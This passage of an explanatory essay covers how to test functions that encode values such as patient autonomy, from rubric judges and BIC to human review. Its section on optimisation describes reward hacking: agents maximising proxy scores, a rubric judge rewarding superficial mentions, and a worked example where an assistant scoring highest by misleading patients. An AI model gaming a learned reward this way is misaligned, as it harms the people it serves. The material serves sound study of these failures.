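Every trained version used the same wording for the criteria, so the choice of aggregation function affects the result even when the values are in plain language. But the better rules recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for some of the rest. In science, regrouping the original criteria helped much less, and the researchers also had to rewrite them.

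Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts.

### The function inside the language model

Defenders of numerical functions can reply that a language model applying a written definition is itself a function. Blair and colleagues' system takes a trajectory and returns 1 or 0, and a rubric judge's verdicts become a score between 0 and 1. These scores depend on the model as well as the text. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, two judges were given the same rubrics, but one agreed with the panel of stronger models on 83% of decisions about medical criteria and the other on 92%.

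The questions about functional form still apply when a judge gives one overall score for a list of criteria. The judge may add the criteria up, apply a threshold or let one outweigh the rest, and because no formula shows which, a designer can only find out by experiment. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a weighted sum this way by editing the answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless change of wording could move it.

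The reply answers the objection that functions are too simple for thick concepts, because the number a function returns can depend on a person's goals, the history of a situation and the likely consequences. Sotala's and de Font-Reaulx's complaints about generalisation are also somewhat weaker, because a language model can use what it has learned about vaccines or aeroplanes to judge a new case.

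It doesn't resolve the objections about incomparable options and impossible rankings, which apply to every complete ranking no matter how a system produces it. A judge could be allowed a third answer, "undecided", but the agent would then need a rule for acting on it. If the judge compares options two at a time, its answers may even be circular, like those of the tallying rule for kidney patients, and then no hidden score would fit them.

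The reply also doesn't give people reasons they can check and correct. A language model can write an explanation of its score, but the explanation may not describe what produced the score. If an agent had an explicit record that Miriam wants the vaccine only to avoid the flu, she could tell it that this year's vaccine doesn't work and see the value of being vaccinated fall to zero. If a language model did the scoring instead, she could add the same sentence to her instructions, but she would have to test whether the score had changed for that reason.

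## Testing which function captures the intended meaning

A sum, a product and a neural network may all fit the judgements available so far, so even a designer who can read every candidate function has to choose between them. Several tests can help, and they check different senses of capturing a value's meaning. A function might reproduce the intended ranking of options, the size of the differences between them, the right verdicts on unfamiliar cases, or the reasons behind the judgements.

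### Accuracy on held-back judgements

The usual test is to fit each candidate function to a portion of people's judgements and count how many of the remaining judgements it predicts. This measures agreement on rankings or verdicts, but the total can hide how little evidence distinguishes two candidates.

Suppose a hospital has two functions for patient autonomy. One averages the team's scores on three norms (informing the patient, following the patient's wishes and not applying pressure), and the other multiplies them. The hospital tests both on 100 yes-or-no judgements. In 90 cases the team respected all the norms or none, and both functions are right. The functions disagree on the other ten, where the average is right seven times and the product three times. The average is therefore 97% accurate and the product 93%, but this is weak evidence that the average is better, because tossing a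 coin for each of the ten cases would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The kidney studies had a similar problem, as the two-stage model and logistic regression both predicted about 90% of real people's choices.

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same difficulty in programs that search for physical laws. A formula can predict very accurately and still look nothing like the true law. If the data cover only a narrow range of values, a program can't distinguish Einstein's rule for converting measurements between moving observers from Galileo's older rule, because the two give noticeably different results only at enormous speeds. The researchers also add irrelevant variables to half of their datasets to see whether a program ignores them. A hospital could easily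 do this by including the patient's bed number as a feature.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of differences. A function that gives the chosen option a probability of 51% scores the same as one that gives it 99%. Cross-entropy loss distinguishes them, but it supports conclusions about the size of differences only if the choice model is right.

If the designer holds back a random selection of judgements, the test cases will resemble the training data. Holding back every case that involves an emergency or a patient with dementia makes the test harder and more informative, because it then covers unfamiliar cases.

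### Penalties for complexity

A function with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can always fit the training data at least as well as a simpler version of itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = 2 × NLL + k × ln(n)

Here k is the number of parameters and n is the number of judgements. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is the sum of −ln(p) over all judgements, where p is the probability the function gave to the actual answer. A lower BIC is better. For numerical ratings, n × ln(RSS / n) can replace the first term, where RSS is the sum of the squared errors. The designer had to choose the penalty in the hospital's formula search, whereas BIC sets it at ln(n) per parameter.

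Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used BIC to choose between value functions for language models. The models chose between gambles and certain amounts of money. One candidate was prospect theory, in which the value of money follows a curve and losses can count for more than gains. A second version allowed gains and losses to have differently shaped curves, which took one more parameter. The model Grok 4.3 made 2,700 choices, with these results:

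| | Same curve shape | Separate curve shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (k) | 3 | 4 |
| NLL | 624.8 | 624.4 |
| 2 × NLL | 1,249.6 | 1,248.8 |
| k × ln(2,700) | 23.7 | 31.6 |
| BIC | 1,273.3 | 1,280.4 |

The extra parameter improved the fit by 0.8 points, less than the 7.9-point penalty for adding it, so the simpler version has the better BIC. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same parameter improved the fit by 114 points, far more than the penalty.

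BIC only ranks the candidate functions against each other, and all of them may fit poorly. Marks and Vollberg found that none of their five candidates fitted Llama 4 Maverick's choices well, and four predicted those choices less accurately than the model's average rate of gambling did. The simplest formula also may not be the true one, as Matsubara and colleagues point out.

With very large datasets, BIC's penalty for extra parameters hardly matters. An extra parameter improves BIC if it lowers the total NLL by more than ln(n) / 2. That is 0.0015 per choice with 2,700 choices, but about 0.0000005 with 15 million, so even a parameter that makes no practical difference can improve BIC. BIC is mainly useful for avoiding functions that fit chance patterns and would therefore do badly on new cases of the same kind. It doesn't directly test any of the four senses.

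### Curves that fit about equally well

Many values plausibly have diminishing returns. A designer might represent them with a logarithmic curve, a × log(x) + b, or a power curve, b × x^a. The two curves often fit the data almost equally well.

Azcona, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete, recurrent, and scalable patterns in human judgement underlie affective picture ratings*, asked about 5,000 people in three groups to rate 48 pictures from −3 to 3. For each category of pictures, they compared a person's average positive or negative rating with how evenly that person's ratings were spread over the pictures. They fitted both curves and calculated R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for.

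| | Logarithmic curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curves for each person, average R² | 0.89–0.96 | 0.84–0.95 |
| One curve for each whole group, R² | 0.86–0.90 | 0.73–0.83 |

The logarithmic and power curves fit the data for individuals almost equally well. There were only six categories, so each person's curve had at most six points, and almost any rising curve with two parameters will fit six points well. The group results favour the logarithm, but the researchers fitted the power curve to the logarithm of the spread, so its R² measures something slightly different. Both curves also relate two properties of the ratings to each other, so they don't show how liking depends on a feature of the pictures.

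Marks and Vollberg also asked language models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. They concluded that a curve described the ratings better than a straight line, but their main candidates were straight lines and power curves, not logarithms. For gains, Claude Sonnet 4.5's power curve was 25 × x^0.03. The logarithmic curve 25 + 0.75 × ln(x) stays within 0.1 points of it over the whole range, so the two can hardly be told apart using ratings of these amounts.

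The way the researchers asked for ratings made much more difference. When GPT-5 nano rated each gain in a separate prompt, the exponent was 0.16, meaning it rated winning £10 about 1.4 times as good as winning £1. When it rated all the amounts in one prompt, the exponent was 0.98 and £10 was rated 9.5 times as good. A designer can use BIC to find the best curve for either set of ratings, but not to decide which set to use. If an agent will compare options side by side, it makes sense to collect the judgements that way too.

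### Using a network to find a simple model's errors

The largest errors of a simple model seem a natural place to look for missing features, but in a large dataset many of them are noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose comparing the simple model with a flexible neural network instead:

1. Fit both to the same data.
2. Find the cases where their predictions differ most.
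3. Look for a principle that these cases share, and add it to the simple model.
4. Repeat until the two predict about equally well.

They tested this on 15.2 million choices from the Moral Machine about which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should spare. Their simple model added up the weights of the characters in each group, with penalties if saving the group required the car to swerve or if its members were crossing illegally. The model had 22 parameters, compared with over 3,000 in the network.

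The simple model's largest error was almost certainly due to incorrect data. In this dilemma, a car could either hit four people or swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of the 649 participants let the people die, while the simple model predicted 11.5%. Only 11% to 26% of participants made that choice in 44 similar dilemmas. The network also predicted a low figure, 16.8%, so the case didn't stand out when the researchers compared the two models.

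The cases that stood out involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In one, the simple model predicted that 70% of participants would sacrifice the person, the network predicted 27%, and 30% actually did. In the simple model, the two penalties together had outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, then others such as a preference for the young over the old, and later combinations of these rules.

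| | Accuracy on held-back choices |
|---|---|
| Simple model | 75.6% |
| Simple model after four rounds of changes | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues calculated that predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, but they used the same choices to identify the majority and to test the predictions.

The changes raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so the stronger evidence comes from three new experiments, whose predictions the researchers registered in advance. One confirmed that participants were less willing to save a criminal than to save other people when the alternative was a dog. In another, participants blamed children less for crossing illegally when no adult was with them, and three of the four differences the researchers expected appeared.

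This method mostly tests whether a function matches people's verdicts. It also suggests their reasons, because each added rule is a readable hypothesis, but a rule can predict people's choices without being what they had in mind. Comparing the network with the simple model can also miss an important feature that both lack. And the method needs enough data for the network's own errors to be smaller than the noise. On small samples of the Moral Machine data, the network predicted worse than the simple model, and a hospital with 450 assessments would probably have the same problem.

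### Comparing whole classes of theories

A theory can fail because its general structure is wrong or because one of its parts uses the wrong function. Researchers who study risky choices, such as choosing between a guaranteed $1 and a 50% chance of $2, have found a way to tell these two failures apart. The method needs a lot of data, and *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, 2019) introduced a dataset with over 240,000 human judgements on more than 13,000 such problems.

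Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used data from this project to compare classes of theories. They had a neural network learn the best curve each class allows for how people value money, instead of choosing a formula themselves. In the strictest class, the value of a payoff depends only on its size, and people weight it by its probability. In the next class, people can also distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. In looser classes, the parts of a gamble can affect each other, and in the loosest, the value of one gamble can depend on the alternative.

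With enough data, the least restrictive class predicted best. The networks had already searched for the best curve in each stricter class, so no other curve could have made those classes predict as well. The researchers then built an interpretable model with two value curves and two ways of weighting probabilities. How much each counts depends on the problem. This model predicted almost as well as the unrestricted network.

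A designer could use the same approach for autonomy by letting a network learn a separate curve for each norm and adding the results. If an unrestricted network with the same inputs still predicts much better, no sum of curves is adequate.

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) disputes part of this result. When one gamble was clearly better than the other, online participants' choices were closer to an even split than those of people in a laboratory, which suggests that the online choices contained more noise. A network trained on the laboratory data, with a model of this noise added, predicted the online choices better than any other model that had not trained on them. Some of what a network learns from a large online dataset may therefore reflect participants' inattention, and testing the network on held-back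 judgements from the same participants won't reveal this.

Newer work also uses language models to propose explanations. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a model to reason in words before predicting people's choices in these problems. Its explanations included dozens of mechanisms, among them both risk-seeking and uncertainty aversion. A list that long can explain almost any choice after the fact, so each mechanism needs its own test on new problems.

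### Questions that separate the candidates

A few well-chosen questions can do more than hundreds of ordinary judgements. Some of them test an axiom that a whole class of functions shares. For example, a sum implies that informing the patient adds the same amount whether or not the team follows the patient's wishes. Suppose a nurse rates four cases for autonomy:

| | Team follows the patient's wishes | Team ignores them |
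|---|---|---|
| Patient is informed | 9 | 3 |
| Patient is not informed | 3 | 1 |

Informing the patient adds 6 points in the first column and 2 in the second. If the ratings measure the size of differences, no sum can represent them. If only the ranking matters, a sum still works, because taking the logarithm of each rating gives 2.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 0, so informing the patient adds 1.1 in both columns. The designer has to decide whether the function must capture the size of differences or only the ranking before concluding that the axiom has failed.

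People answer inconsistently, which complicates these tests. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, as participants did for the difficult pair of kidney patients, two questions that should have the same answer will get different ones 24% of the time by chance. Asking each question three times and using the majority answer lowers this to about 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

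Other questions are meant to test particular candidate functions. In the next table, each norm has a score from 0 to 1, and the last three columns show the autonomy scores under three candidates, one per column.

| | Information | Wishes | No pressure | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
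| Case C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

If someone thinks A respected autonomy better than B, their judgement matches the average but not the product or the lowest score. If they think B did better, they can then compare B with C, where C ranks higher by the product and B ranks higher by the lowest score. Two questions are enough to choose among the three functions, at least for a person who answers consistently.

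These cases test the ranking where ordinary cases provide little evidence. They can also break up correlations, such as the one that made a driver who cared only about time seem to care about fuel. But they can't show that all three functions are wrong, and people's answers may be less reliable for situations they have never faced.

### Review by the people the function models

Unlike these tests, review involves asking people whether they recognise the function as their own, so it provides the most direct evidence about reasons. It can also expose errors shared across the training data, such as the omission of a norm that nobody measured.

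People may accept a plausible curve out of politeness, or adopt it because a computer produced it. A designer can check for this by showing each person two unlabeled functions, their own and a colleague's, and asking them to choose one. If 20 clinicians guess at random, about ten will pick their own, and there is only a 2% chance that 15 or more will. The test works only if the clinicians' functions differ noticeably.

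Most people will find it easier to review a function's consequences than its formula. The designer can tell reviewers that a team that pressures a patient scores 0 for autonomy, however well it informed the patient, rather than ask them whether autonomy is a product. For patient autonomy, the reviewers should include patients, who may object to a definition that every doctor accepts. Reviewers' sincere endorsement doesn't prove that the function matches how they reach their judgements, because they may not know how they reach them.

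### Behaviour when an agent optimises the function

A function can pass every test so far and still fail when an agent searches for the options with the highest scores. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed seems a reasonable stand-in for good traffic flow. When self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under ordinary driving. Correlations between the stand-in and the real goal also broke down in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in the training of a language model.

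Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They compare a learned function's average error on the data with the agent's regret, meaning how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy, judged by the true function. Regret can be high even when this error is low. If the situations and actions involved in a high-regret policy make up less than a share ε of the data, then some learned function has an average error of at most ε, relative to the range of the true scores, and still makes that policy optimal.

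Suppose an assistant that talks to patients has three possible responses:

| | Share of the data | True autonomy score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the options and asks | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Decides without asking | 39% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Misleads the patient into agreeing | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The learned function is exactly right on 99% of the data, and its average error is only 0.011. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring option will always mislead the patient, which gives it the largest possible regret.

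Fluri and colleagues also prove that a low enough error does guarantee low regret if the data include every action in every situation. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a formula for how low it must be when an agent makes a single choice in each situation:

regret ≤ 2 × √(C − 1) × γ

Here γ² is a limit on the average squared error, ignoring any amount that the function adds equally to all the options in a situation. C depends on the rarest option that some function in the hypothesis class would choose. If that option makes up 1% of the data, as in the example, C is 100, and keeping regret below 0.1 requires a γ of about 0.005, but the actual γ is 0.11. If each response made up a third of the data, C would be 3 and a γ of 0.035 would be enough. Collecting more judgements about rare but dangerous options can therefore help more than collecting more judgements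 overall. The formula assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true function, apart from an amount added equally to all options.

Lee and colleagues also analyse a cautious agent that subtracts a penalty from the scores of options that are rare in the data. In the example, this lowers the score for misleading the patient from 1.1 to 0.01 and the score for asking from 1 to 0.91, so the agent asks. But to set the penalty, the designer has to know how large the function's errors could be.

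Laidlaw and colleagues similarly prove that, for agents that act over many steps, penalising departures from ordinary behaviour can guarantee an improvement, but the necessary penalty depends on how closely the learned and true functions are correlated. Fluri and colleagues show that mismatches can persist even with such penalties, so testing is still necessary.

A designer can test this by having the assistant write several drafts and send the one with the highest score, then gradually increasing the number of drafts. Suppose 1% of drafts mislead the patient, as in the data, and the function scores those highest. The assistant then misleads the patient 1% of the time with one draft, 10% with ten, and 63% with 100. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which studies this method, gives a limit on regret that grows with the function's largest error. At each stage, people should judge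 the winning responses without seeing their scores. If the scores keep rising while people's judgements get worse, the function has failed. This is the hardest test of the function's verdicts on unfamiliar cases, although a stronger agent may later find failures that the test missed.

### An order of steps for patient autonomy

Suppose a hospital wants a program to compare treatment plans partly by how well they respect patient autonomy. The cheap tests that can rule out whole classes of functions should come first:

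1. **Decide what the scores are for.** If the program only ranks plans by autonomy, the order is enough. If it will trade autonomy off against beneficence, the size of the differences matters too.
2. **Check the inputs.** Ask doctors, nurses and patients for pairs of cases that have the same inputs but differ in autonomy. The earlier hospital study would have failed here, because it didn't record whether the team did what the patient wanted.
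3. **List candidates that make different moral assumptions.** The average, the product and the lowest score are a good start, along with a rule that any coercion gives a score of 0.
4. **Ask the questions that separate them.** Use cases like A, B and C, repeat each question on different days, and analyse each person's answers separately in case people fall into distinct groups.
5. **Fit the remaining candidates to ordinary cases.** Hold back whole categories, such as emergencies, and look at the cases where the candidates disagree. Use BIC to decide whether an extra parameter is worthwhile. With many thousands of judgements, compare the best candidate with a neural network and look for a missing principle.
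6. **Show people the consequences.** Include some from a rival function as a check, and ask for reasons when someone objects.
7. **Let an agent search for high-scoring plans in a simulation.** Have people judge the winners, add the failures to the data and return to the step that could have prevented them. A plan that scores well because the patient never heard about the alternatives points to a missing input, so the hospital should return to step 2.
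8. **Run a final test on new cases.** The designer has by now used the earlier ones to make decisions, so they no longer give a fair estimate of accuracy.

If two candidate functions remain after testing, the hospital can run both. When they rank the plans differently, it can send the case to a doctor, who should discuss it with the patient. Those cases are also the most useful to add to the data.
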